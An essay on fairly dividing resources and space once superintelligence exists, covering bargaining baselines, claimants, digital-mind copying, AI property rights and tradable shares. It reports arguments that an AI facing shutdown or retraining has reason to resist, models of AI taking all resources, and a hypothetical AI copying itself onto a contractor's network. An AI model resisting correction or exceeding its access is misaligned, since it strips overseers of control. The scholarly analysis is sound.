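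*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, applies the model to AI. In its version, an AI that is stronger than every human takes everything if it always benefits from more resources. If it stops benefiting at some point, humans keep what is left.

Gans also considers an AI that starts weak and must spend resources to become stronger. Suppose each person holds 10 credits, and becoming strong enough to overpower each additional person always costs 6. If the AI can pay for each step from what it already holds, it continues until it has taken everything. If the cost instead rises steadily from the weakest person to the strongest and passes 10 partway, the AI stops there, and the stronger people keep their property.

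The basic model assumes that using force uses up no resources and that weaker people cannot band together. Ana could then take all 1,000 credits without loss. Her fallback would be 1,000, Ben's would be 0, and there would be no surplus to split. Ben would still get nothing if there were a million credits. He gets 100 credits in the conflict row of the table only because fighting would destroy 200 and Ana gains by avoiding it.

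### Why preparing threats pays

If the fallback is the expected result of a fight, people can improve their terms by preparing for one. Suppose Ana and Ben would each end a fight with 400 credits, and the fighting would destroy another 200. If they avoid the fight and split that surplus of 200 evenly, each gets 500. Now suppose Ana first spends 10 credits on a weapon that would cost Ben 100 in a fight. Their total falls to 990, her fallback falls to 390, and his falls to 300. Splitting the new surplus of 300 evenly gives her 540 and him 450, even though she never uses the weapon.

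Ben can buy the same weapon. In this table, Ana's result comes first.

| | Ben does not arm | Ben arms |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not arm | 500 and 500 | 450 and 540 |
| Ana arms | 540 and 450 | 490 and 490 |

Ana and Ben each gain by arming, whatever the other does, but if both arm, each ends up 10 credits poorer than if neither had. A weapon can be worth having even if using it would hurt its owner. If using one would cost Ana 50 credits and Ben 100, owning it would still add 25 credits to her share, so she would gain if the weapon cost less than 25.

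Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where threats matter. The threat point is what each person would get if both carried out their most effective threats. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* studies a similar sequence with more players, in which every group chooses a joint threat and then a settlement rule determines the outcome.

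A working enforcer would prevent people from carrying out violent threats. But if its designers planned to divide resources according to who would have won a war, governments and companies would have a reason to arm before the regime began. The designers could base the division on military strength at some earlier date, so that weapons acquired later wouldn't increase anyone's share, or they could ignore military strength altogether. Either policy might fail if a newly armed country could block the regime. Bostrom and colleagues exclude advice that would have each side focus more on attacking the other, because nobody would want everyone to follow it.

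Gans's paper suggests one limit on arming. He supposes that an AI built to make paperclips can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs. An AI specialised in gaining power would take all the resources and leave none for paperclips, so the first AI does not switch it on. This result depends on the assumption that an AI cannot make itself more powerful directly, but the same danger could still deter Ana from building a weapon she might not be able to control.

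### Gauthier's rule against taking advantage

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) wanted to keep the bargaining but exclude the gains from coercion. He rejects both Buchanan's natural distribution and the threat point as the baseline. Under his version of the proviso, which he derived from Nozick's reading of Locke, people may not better their own situation by worsening someone else's. He judges better and worse against what each person would have if the other were absent.

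The rule permits some harm. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) takes an example from the book in which someone upstream dumps waste in a river and harms a person downstream. If the two have no other dealings, the polluter has not broken the rule, because he would have been just as well off if nobody lived downstream.

Torek also explains Gauthier's objections to Buchanan. Once people have stopped fighting, a threat to start again isn't credible, because a return to fighting would benefit no one. And if successful raiders got better terms, others would start raiding before they bargained.

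In the 1,000-credit example, Gauthier's rule excludes the 800 that Ana could win by fighting, but the 900 she could make alone may still count. If it does, she gets 949.5 after an equal split of the surplus. The rule removes the reward for threats but leaves most of the reward for owning better machines. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) calls Gauthier's theory of distributive justice partial because it applies only to the gains from joint endeavours.

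Torek doubts that the rule can establish who owns natural resources. In a simplified world that Gauthier borrows from Buchanan, a scarce good falls from the sky, and Gauthier lets people keep whatever lands on them. Torek replies that if some of it happens to bounce off Ben's head, then without Ben it would have fallen to the ground, where Ana could have picked it up. Taking it leaves her no better off than she would be if Ben did not exist, so the rule does not forbid it.

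Torek's reasoning also weakens Ana's claim to her 900 credits. If she farms the best soil and Ben has to farm worse soil, he may take enough of her crop to be as well off as he would have been without her. He could make the same argument if her 900 credits came from asteroids that he could otherwise have mined. Gauthier's rule is a good reason to ignore threats, but on Torek's reading it doesn't settle who owns asteroids and sunlight.

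Gauthier also argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology. A reliable enforcer would weaken this argument, since it could make an exploitative agreement last as long as a fair one.

### What abundance still changes

A larger total leaves more room for agreement. With 1,000 credits available and fallbacks of 9 and 1, any division that gives Ana between 9 and 999 leaves nobody worse off. If cooperation produced only 12 credits, her share would have to be between 9 and 11.

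Mistakes about the fallbacks would also matter less. Suppose nobody knows whether Ben's fallback is 1 credit or 21. If they split the surplus equally, the difference changes his share by 10 credits, or 1 percent of the 1,000-credit total. If the total were 12 credits, they would not know whether any deal could benefit them both.

Ana and Ben also have more to lose if the talks fail, because the surplus is 990 credits instead of 2. Bostrom and colleagues add that failing to cooperate over superintelligence could be catastrophic. Someone might discover a cheap way to destroy humanity that only extreme global surveillance could stop, or developers racing one another might neglect safety.

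But a larger prize also gives people more reason to hold out for a better share. In Rasmusen's model, two people each choose how tough to be. Being tougher gets a person a larger share if they agree but makes agreement less likely. In his simplest example, both are equally tough and split the total evenly if they agree, but the talks break down half the time. With other assumptions about how toughness causes breakdown, the risk of breakdown can be close to zero.

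In the simplest example, if both people value credits linearly and get nothing when talks fail, making the total a thousand times larger would not reduce the risk of failure, because it would multiply the gains from bargaining hard and the losses from breakdown by the same amount. A larger total is more likely to help if people value each additional credit less than the last and therefore fear losing everything more than they want a larger share.

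### What evidence could settle

The four baselines give similar results unless one person can get most of the new wealth alone or by force. If a fight would leave Ana and Ben with 1 credit each, splitting the surplus over that baseline evenly gives them 500 each, within 4 credits of what each gets under the other three baselines. Evidence that force would be useless could therefore settle much of the dispute, as long as everyone accepted an even split of the surplus. Better forecasts could also show how much Ana's machines would produce without Ben's help, or what Ben would have earned in a world without advanced AI.

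Such evidence would not show that the surplus should be split evenly. Koons (1994) treats defining fairness as essentially a coordination problem, and uses this to criticise Gauthier's choice of baseline. In a coordination problem, several rules could work if everyone followed them, so rational people can settle on different ones.

Evidence also cannot settle whether strength should count toward the baseline. Suppose a perfect forecast showed that Ana would win 800 credits in a fight. Buchanan could use it to predict the terms she would accept, while Gauthier would say that those credits must not count toward her starting position in the bargain.

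## Who counts as a claimant

So far, Ana and Ben have mostly divided things between themselves. In a real division, somebody has to decide who else gets a share, and that decision can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose an enforcer has 1,000 units to divide among ten people, and Ben, the poorest, owns a twentieth of their combined wealth. He gets 50 units if the enforcer divides them in proportion to wealth and 100 if it divides them equally. If the regime also recognises 990 digital minds as claimants, his equal share falls to 1 unit.

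Every position in the dispute needs a list of claimants. Supporters of equal shares need to know how many shares to make. Designers who protect existing holdings have to decide whether money in an AI system's account belongs to the system or to its developer. Under first use, an asteroid that a self-directed probe reaches could belong to the probe or to whoever launched it. Even the argument from abundance depends on the list, because a good minimum for everyone takes only a small share of resources as long as the number of claimants stays limited.

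### Persons or communities

Governments already control territory on behalf of their citizens, so designers might divide space among countries, or among whatever communities exist when the regime begins. But communities differ in size, and they can split. Suppose the enforcer divides 1,100 units equally between a town of 1,000 people and a village of 100. Each townsperson then has 0.55 units, and each villager has 5.5.

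If Ana's town declares itself ten separate towns before the division, there are eleven communities of 100 people, and everyone has 1 unit. Ben's village could respond by splitting into households. If communities lose nothing by splitting, they stop only when each consists of one person.

Designers could remove the reward for splitting by giving each community resources in proportion to its population. Whoever runs the community would still control those resources, which matters most to members who want to leave.

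### What leavers take

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends letting communities run themselves. He describes a free society as a collection of communities under separate authorities, none of which may impose its idea of justice on the others. He would allow a community to be strict or illiberal as long as its members are free to leave, and he holds that people are no less free to leave when leaving means giving up a great deal.

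The Supreme Court of Canada reached a result that fits this view in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). A Hutterite colony, which held all its property in common, had expelled members who joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the assets they had helped build, and the court refused. The colony could argue that these members had accepted common ownership, and that property is no longer held in common if anyone may withdraw a share.

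Critics reply that leaving with nothing is not a real option. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that women in strict communities often have less education and marry early, so those with the most reason to leave may be the least able to.

A boundary-enforcing regime could make this problem much worse. Someone who leaves a Hutterite colony today can stand on a public road and look for work. If the initial division has assigned every place to some community, the enforcer would stop her old community from holding her, but it would also keep her out of everywhere else unless another community agreed to admit her. If machines do all the work, she may have nothing to offer in return.

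Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) avoids this problem by supplying land. In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an unsettled chain of islands, and any group large enough to sustain itself can found its own society there. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes the narrow mandate of UniGov, the archipelago's global institution, as ensuring that every society respects the right of exit.

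People who leave a community can move to an empty island while any remain. Once the islands filled up, UniGov would have to get land from the communities that held it, and would need taxes to pay for the land and for its own policing. A guarantee that everyone can leave and live somewhere else therefore gives each person a small claim on other people's holdings.

How much leavers take also affects the people who stay. Suppose a community of 1,000 people holds 1,000 units and 100 members leave. If shares are not portable, the leavers get nothing and each remaining member has 1.11 units instead of 1. A majority could therefore gain 11 percent by making life unpleasant enough that a minority leaves, without crossing anyone's boundary. If shares are portable, the leavers take 100 units and everyone still has 1.

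Portable shares cause trouble when some of a community's resource needs do not shrink with its population. Suppose the 1,000 people live in a space habitat whose hull takes 500 units to maintain, however many people live inside. Before anyone leaves, each person has 0.5 units to live on. This table shows what happens when 100 people leave.

| Each leaver takes | The community keeps | Each stayer has after maintenance |
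|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 units | 950 | 0.50 |
| 1 unit | 900 | 0.44 |

If 500 people left with full shares, the others could maintain the hull but would have nothing to live on, so a large group could win concessions just by threatening to leave. If each leaver takes 0.5 units instead, the position of those who stay doesn't change, however many people leave. This seems the fairest of the three options, although the leavers may then have to provide a new hull out of half a share each.

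### Children and later generations

People born after the initial division raise a similar problem. Suppose Ana and her partner have 100 units each, as do Ben and his partner. Ana and her partner then have four children, while Ben and his partner have none.

| Rule for newcomers | Ana and her partner, each | Their children, each | Ben and his partner, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh share, with everything redivided | 50 | 50 | 50 |
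| A share from the parents | 33 | 33 | 100 |
| No share | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Redividing everything treats the children as equals, but Ben loses half his share because of a decision Ana made. It also rewards large families, since Ana's household goes from 200 units to 300. Taking the children's shares from their parents protects Ben but leaves the children poorer than he is, through no fault of their own. Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space is a stricter version of this rule, because people must set aside enough for a new citizen before creating one. If children get no share, they depend on gifts, and an unkind parent could leave them with nothing.

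Fresh shares become very small if the population keeps growing. At 1 percent a year, a population multiplies about 21,000 times in 1,000 years, so equal shares redrawn for everyone shrink by the same factor. If today's 8 billion people kept growing in number at this rate, an equal share of the Sun's whole output would still be 2.4 trillion watts after 1,000 years. After a little over 3,000 years, it would be only about as much power as each person uses now. Another 100 billion stars as bright as the Sun would postpone this by only about 2,500 years, and most of the Milky Way's stars are too far away to reach in that time, even at the speed of light.

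Designers could keep a reserve for newcomers instead of redividing. If they held back 999 of every 1,000 units and gave each newborn the same amount as each first claimant, the reserve would last about 700 years with the population growing 1 percent a year. Human populations may not grow that long, since birth rates have fallen in most of the world. But if people stopped dying of old age, even a low birth rate would make the population grow.

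Steiner's theory faces a related difficulty. If all people who will ever live have equal claims to natural resources, the size of each share depends on how many people there will be, which nobody knows. If generations continue without end, each share shrinks to almost nothing. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner replies that people who do not yet exist have no rights against the living. He thinks of a right as a choice that the law protects, and only someone who exists can make a choice. For similar reasons he denies that the dead can own property, so their estates can be shared among the living, including people born since the first division.

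This reply works reasonably well while people die. If ageing ends, or if most people are digital minds that can run for as long as they have energy, few estates will return to the common pool. Steiner could still require owners to keep paying into a fund for everyone alive, but each person's share would shrink as the population grew.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) are more open to claims by the dead. They note that the dead might benefit if others carried out their wishes or built replicas of them. They consider it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, and very plausible that past generations should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation. Since more than 100 billion people have died, equal shares would leave the 8 billion now living with about 7 percent.

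### Copies of digital minds

Digital minds can multiply much faster than people if they have the hardware. Starting from one, a population that doubled every day would outnumber humanity in 33 days.

Suppose nine humans and Ana, who is now a digital mind, are about to divide 1,000 units equally. Each expects 100. If Ana makes 990 copies of herself before the division and each copy has a claim, there are 1,000 claimants. The nine humans get 9 units between them, and Ana and her copies get 991. Under this rule, whoever copies fastest gains most, and announcing the date of the division would start a race to make copies.

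Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, show that widely accepted principles could leave humans with too little to live on. If digital minds have as strong a claim to a universal basic income as humans do, rapid copying would soon exhaust the budget, and equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards what a digital mind needs. Dividing the money according to how much it benefits each recipient would not help humans either, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

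Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being from resources than humans do. One is copying. Digital minds might also need fewer resources to live, think thousands of times faster or feel far more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom call a being superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. A simple utilitarian view implies that humans should give such beings everything, even if humanity then dies out.

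*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this argument confuses individuals with groups. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual, whereas copying only makes a group larger. If each of Ana's copies benefits from a unit exactly as much as Ben does, none of them has a stronger claim than his, and people who compare claims one at a time need not accept that the copies outweigh him. But this does not protect Ben's share under equal division, which depends on the number of claimants, not on how much each benefits.

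### Treating copies as one claimant

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing restrictions on digital minds by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They imagine that anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably ration births or require parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share a single vote with their duplicates.

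If the last idea were applied to resources, Ana and all her copies would count as one claimant. They would share 100 units, or about 0.1 each, and each human would keep 100. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related AIs may share rights and responsibilities. They point out that the law already holds people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two AI copies may have more in common with each other than a person has with their distant past self.

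However, after a century of separate lives, two copies may differ as much as siblings do, and counting them as one person would then be hard to defend. If the enforcer gave copies separate shares once they differed enough, Ana could make copies and wait. She could also avoid the rule by altering each copy slightly, or by training a new mind that shared her goals.

A rule that makes copies split the original's share is unfair to someone who was copied without consent. If a thief made a thousand copies of Ana, she would have to split her share with all of them. Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a digital mind to kidnapping. If an enforcer failed to prevent the copying, it could charge the thief for the copies' upkeep.

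Even if Ana consents, a new copy has only 0.1 units and never chose to exist. In this respect, the one-claimant rule resembles taking children's shares from their parents. Requiring a bond would improve the rule, because Ana could then make only as many copies as she could support.

### A separate share for humanity

Another way to protect humans from dilution is to set aside a fixed part of everything for them. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

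- All resources go to humans.
- All resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 percent to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. It argues that the third is almost exactly as good as the second for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90 percent as good as the first for an ordinary human, because digital minds would make the future so rich. If the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies like the Milky Way, 0.01 percent of it would give each living human about 25 million stars, however many copies the digital minds made of themselves.

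In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several possible minimums for humanity. They find the case for each plausible, but weaker as the amount rises. Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life, and to at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, or about 2 million stars each by the same estimate. Existing humanity as a whole might control something like 10 percent of the total.

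Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that special treatment for humans might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. But they think reserving a share for humans could be a defensible compromise, and point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

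The designers would still have to decide who belongs to humanity. Suppose a woman uploads her mind and makes a million copies. If all the copies count as human, copying can dilute the human share after all. If uploading removes her from the human group, she loses her claim just by changing what she is made of, which is hard to reconcile with the principle about moral status.

### How to count AIs

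Counting copies also requires knowing where one AI ends and another begins. Filan (2025) discussed this problem with Peter Salib, a law professor, in *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Filan suggested that one AI might be a copy of a model's weights (the numbers set during training), the weights plus the software around them, or a single conversation.

These choices could give very different results. Suppose one copy of a model is holding 2 billion conversations when the enforcer divides the resources equally among AIs and 8 billion humans. If the weights count as one claimant, the model gets about one eight-billionth of the total. If each conversation counts as a claimant, the conversations together get a fifth.

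Salib doubted that there is a single natural answer and preferred to choose whichever unit causes the fewest practical and social problems. He pointed out that property once belonged to households, in practice to the father, and that individual ownership was an improvement, though the older system had worked to some extent. The law also treats a corporation with thousands of employees as one owner, and lets people take on debts that their future selves must repay.

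He and Filan thought it made more sense to group AIs that want similar things and can communicate. Communication would matter a great deal over long distances. If two copies of Ana counted as one claimant but lived in different galaxies, either could consent to something that ruined the other before the other heard about it.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects more generally that Bostrom and Shulman try to adapt something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories will no longer apply. Salib's approach partly answers this, since a legal unit can be useful without matching anything fundamental. But a unit that works for contracts may work badly for dividing the universe, because much more depends on how many units there are.

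Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, examine a similar problem in assigning legal responsibility. In their example, a person lets an AI system improve a slow internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and brings in a group of cheap open-source ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because one or more of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can say how many were responsible.

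Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from thick identification, which separates AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals. Thick identification is meant to let the law penalise the AI that caused harm, which matters when its owner could not reasonably have predicted or prevented what it did. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

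Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, including compute, and anyone acting for it would need its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect stable agents to form around these resources:

1. An AI needs compute and money to pursue almost any goal.
2. The AIs managing an A-corp therefore have reason to share control only with others that want the same things, since a manager with different goals could spend everything.
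3. A-corps that choose badly lose their resources and disappear.
4. The survivors behave like single agents, and avoid breaking the law because fines would cost them resources.

This is a promising way to assign blame, but it helps less with an initial division. A-corps acquire clear identities because they already control property, but designers need to know who the claimants are before they distribute any. If each A-corp got an equal share, a human could register a million of them the day before the division. The designers could avoid this by counting only the A-corps' human owners as claimants, but then the AIs running the A-corps would have no claims of their own.

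### AIs as owners

An AI can have a right to own things without being entitled to an initial share. The best-known recent arguments for AI property rights concern only the right to own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting capable AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. They think these rights would make humans safer.

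Under present law, a developer that discovers an AI has unwanted goals can switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would then achieve little or none of those goals. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

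Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade to keep humans and AIs at peace. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But a court could enforce a smaller bargain. For example, humans might sell an AI time on a cluster of chips in return for a cure for one kind of cancer, and both sides could make another bargain the next day. The gains from repeated trade keep accumulating, while a war can happen only once, so peace eventually becomes more valuable than attacking.

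Salib concedes that the argument applies only to moderately powerful AIs. A weak AI poses no threat, and one strong enough to win easily might gain more from war. An enforcer would stop either side from attacking. But the argument still matters for the years before enforcement begins, because AIs that expect the regime to treat them as property have a reason to resist it.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same property and contract rights on the grounds that they would help improve economic outcomes. It notes that AI workers could speed up economic progress as much as a new Industrial Revolution would.

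A reader in the forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends partly on whether humans remain relatively good at producing something, and also mentioned cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards services as manufacturing becomes more productive. If people still wanted some services from other humans, those services could make up a large part of the economy. This is a reason to expect some human income to survive, but a weak one if AIs can provide every service people want.

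In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs with property would protect everyone's titles for fear of losing their own, even if humans were not useful. He told Filan in *48*, a later episode of the same podcast, that only AIs with persistent desires should qualify as owners, which he thought ruled out then-current models such as Claude Opus 4.5. AIs that qualified could refuse work, demand wages and own land or shares. Humans could no longer own these AIs, but could still own the companies that made them. Existing holdings would therefore change on the day AIs became owners, which Assadi compares to the abolition of slavery.

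Filan objected that productive AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied by imagining three grades of AI. Humans become useless first, but the weakest AIs know that they will probably be next and want to keep their savings, so they have a reason to oppose any rule that the useless lose their property. Assadi also considered that AIs might avoid obsolescence by upgrading, and asked why humans could not upgrade too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can inspect their workings and record how they learned. If he is right, AIs might have less reason to identify with humans than Assadi supposes.

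Assadi also thinks that paying AIs wages would encourage companies to align them. A company could recover its training costs only if its AIs wanted to pay it back, so it would have to create AIs that shared its aims.

This incentive would become dangerous if every AI also received a share of the initial division. A company could train a million AIs that sincerely wanted to give it their shares, and the enforcer would treat each transfer as voluntary. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI's informed consent does not reliably protect its interests, particularly when a designer has engineered that consent.

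A regime could instead let AIs keep what they earn but give them no initial share. Each AI would have to pay for its own compute, and might stop existing if its income fell. A guaranteed minimum of compute would prevent this, but the regime would have to limit copying to keep the guarantee affordable.

Early AIs may have a stronger claim than later ones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and propose preserving copies of them so that they can benefit once it is safe. They also think aligned AIs may deserve compensation for the great benefits they bring. If so, the enforcer might have one of the strongest claims.

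## Whether shares can be sold and the division reopened

Once the designers have listed the claimants and chosen a rule, the enforcer can hand out the shares. If owners may then sell them, give them away or bet them, who owns what could change completely within a few years, even though the parties to each exchange consented.

### Nozick's basketball player

Nozick's best-known argument, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is about this problem. He asks readers to start from whatever distribution they consider just, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people come to watch in one season, and he earns $250,000, far more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on seeing him play, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before.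 Nozick sees nothing unjust in the result. He concludes that nobody can preserve a pattern such as equality without continually stopping people from using their shares as they wish or taking back what others have chosen to give them.

Cohen replied that the people who stayed at home may have lost something, because what a share is worth to its owner depends on what other people own. Someone with 100 credits can bid for a house when everyone else has 100 credits too, but has no chance against a neighbour with 250,000. Cohen thought one reason to limit holdings, however people acquired them, is to prevent some people from gaining too much power over others. The fans' children, who did not agree to any of this, will also grow up in the more unequal society.

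Cohen also discussed exchanges that people make in ignorance. Suppose Ben sells Ana a stone for very little when both think it is glass, and it turns out to be a diamond. Neither has cheated the other, but Cohen doubted that justice is fully served if Ana keeps it. Someone who sold a galaxy in the first year of a regime might know even less about its value.

Nozick is right that free exchange upsets patterns, but his argument assumes that the original shares came with a full right to transfer them. A division could assign narrower rights. If Ana receives a star she may use but not sell, an enforcer that ignores her attempt to sell it takes away no right she had. The designers would still have to explain why she should get only the narrower right.

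### How AI 2040 would divide space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover the division of space. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material out of the main scenario because they worried that discussing auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

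*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique from the same month, attributes these ideas to the epilogue and supplement:

- Claims to space go to people broadly, and owners may trade them for assets on Earth.
- There might be a waiting period before anyone can sell, which the supplement describes as somewhat paternalistic.
- The regime might distribute 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on.
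- One plan would give 10 percent of resources to people who behaved altruistically.

This is a critic's account, but other readers describe the plan similarly. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put each person's expected share at a ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach. The scenario also bans slavery and torture. The supplement's nightwatchmen, which Forethought later developed into a fuller proposal, would protect whatever ownership resulted from the trading.

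The team treats these details as tentative. A reader asked why the delegates in the scenario do not have superintelligent advisers solve moral philosophy before they negotiate. One team member agreed that people should mostly hand such questions to the AIs. The team had wanted to sketch what a solution might look like in practice.

The critique is especially sceptical of the reward for altruists. It argues that people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich instead of being good and hoping for a prize, and that people could easily game the scheme. If 1 percent of people qualified for the 10 percent set aside for altruists, and everyone shared the other 90 percent equally, each altruist would get about 12 times as much as anyone else. A superintelligence might be good at telling kindness from ambition, but once it announced the prize, the two would often lead to the same behaviour.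 It could avoid this by rewarding only what people did before the announcement, but then the prize wouldn't encourage anyone to be altruistic.

### Whether people would sell

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* mainly objects that tradable claims lead back to the old distribution of wealth. People who are rich when AGI arrives can buy galaxies from people who are not, and the enforcer will then protect their purchases forever. The critique calls the sellers a permanent underclass, though one that would be rich by the standards of 2026. One reason for its objection is that people with fewer resources might die much sooner. Another is that anyone who expects to be stuck with whatever they hold when AGI arrives has a reason to take reckless risks now and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

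A commenter on the project's announcement doubted that many people would sell their shares, or even could. If everyone on Earth owns a piece of the universe, there may not be enough money to buy out more than a small minority. Based on the wealth figures used earlier to divide the stars, people worth over $1 million could pay about $27,000 for each person's claim if they spent everything they had.

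People in AI 2040 would have little need for that money. Alexander describes a citizen's dividend that, adjusted for falling prices, reaches $1.6 million per person per year in 2035. The rich would also have more to spend. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If every fortune grew that much, the same buyers could offer about $5.3 million for each claim. That seems a low price for two or three galaxies, since it equals little more than three years of the dividend.

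The old distribution is unlikely to return in full if people have a secure income and understand what they own. But buyers don't need everyone to sell. They could start with people who are in debt, badly advised or indifferent to space, and continue for centuries. They would also own most of the land on Earth, and money can't create more of it, so someone who cares about living in a particular valley may give up a galaxy for a house there.

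### Shares that nobody can sell

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes making the shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The critique notes that the law already restricts similar transfers. Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits or most pension rights, many countries ban the sale of organs, and some trusts stop beneficiaries from transferring payments they have not yet received.

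A ban would block trades that benefit both sides. Ben and Ana, for example, could not have exchanged distant stars for nearby ones. The critique replies that societies already accept such limits when people would be selling their own future, since nobody may sell themselves into slavery. This would not persuade Nozick, who thought a free system would allow such a sale. Selling a galaxy also isn't always like selling oneself into slavery, because a person who sells two of their three galaxies still has plenty to live on.

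The designers could ban people from selling stars for assets on Earth but let them swap stars for other stars. This would help Ben, but Ana would then own 99.9 percent of all the stars, which is the kind of concentration the ban was meant to prevent. So the designers have to decide whether they object to concentration itself or only to sales that people make out of need or ignorance. A guaranteed minimum that nobody can sell would address need while leaving people free to trade the rest.

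Inalienable resources might also go to waste if their owners had no use for them. According to the critique, nearly everyone would probably find some use, even if they only mined their share and sent the output home. But if owners may sell the output, Ana can offer Ben a lump sum today for everything his star will produce in the next million years, which would amount to buying the star. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to refuse to uphold contracts for output beyond some date, which the designers would have to choose.

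### Dividing space in stages

The critique's other remedy is to leave most of space unassigned. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, perhaps partly by existing wealth if politics required it. A future competition or civic process would assign the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light years away, then the next shell, and so on. If one round went badly, people could change the rules before the next.

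The shells would be extremely uneven. Roughly ten million stars lie within 1,000 light years of Earth, about one for every 800 people, and they make up only a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way. Beyond our galaxy, most shells would contain almost nothing until they reached Andromeda, some 2.5 million light years away. Reaching the edge of the accessible universe would take more than 10 million rounds. Dividing by percentage instead of distance, as in the supplement, avoids this problem. But if each date is ten times later than the one before, the last tenth would wait 10 billion years. By then, cosmic expansion would have put most of the galaxies beyond reach unless probes had already gone to hold them.

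Shorter delays would lose little. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that each year of delay reduces what humanity could reach by about one five-billionth. Waiting 1,000 years would therefore lose about 4,000 of 20 billion galaxies.

Staged release limits concentration only if people can't sell their place in later rounds. Suppose Ana and Ben will share 100 units over ten rounds, with 5 units each per round. Ben sells Ana his units from the first two rounds, regrets it and keeps the rest, so he ends up with 40 units and Ana with 60. If he had sold her his share of all ten rounds at the start, he would have none. The method therefore needs limited inalienability, under which people may sell units they have received but not their claims to future units.

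A reader objected that people could clone themselves to win later rounds. The critic suggested counting a person's clones as the same claimant, and said that forcing other descendants to share one's aims might violate the universal rights in AI 2040's epilogue. The critic also saw that people might use their early winnings to enhance themselves and win later rounds, and thought those rounds would need some adjustment to keep them fair. This could be a serious problem in a competition, but it would matter less if each round gave everyone an equal share.

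### Three historical cases

Governments have given large numbers of people shares in land or companies before, with different rules about resale.

| | Russian vouchers | Dawes Act allotments | Alaska Native shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1992 | 1887 | 1971 |
| Recipients | More than 140 million citizens | Members of many Native American tribes | About 80,000 Alaska Natives |
| Typical share | One voucher each | 160 acres for the head of a family | 100 shares in a regional corporation |
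| Limit on sale | None | 25 years, which officials could shorten | 20 years, later extended indefinitely |
| Result | Many people sold cheaply | Owners lost about two-thirds of the allotted land | Shares remain largely in Native hands |

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* cites Russia's voucher scheme as a warning. From October 1992, Russians could pay 25 roubles for a voucher with a face value of 10,000. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and ninefold in 1993, wiping out people's savings. Vouchers often sold for less than $20. According to the critique, control was in a few hands within a decade.

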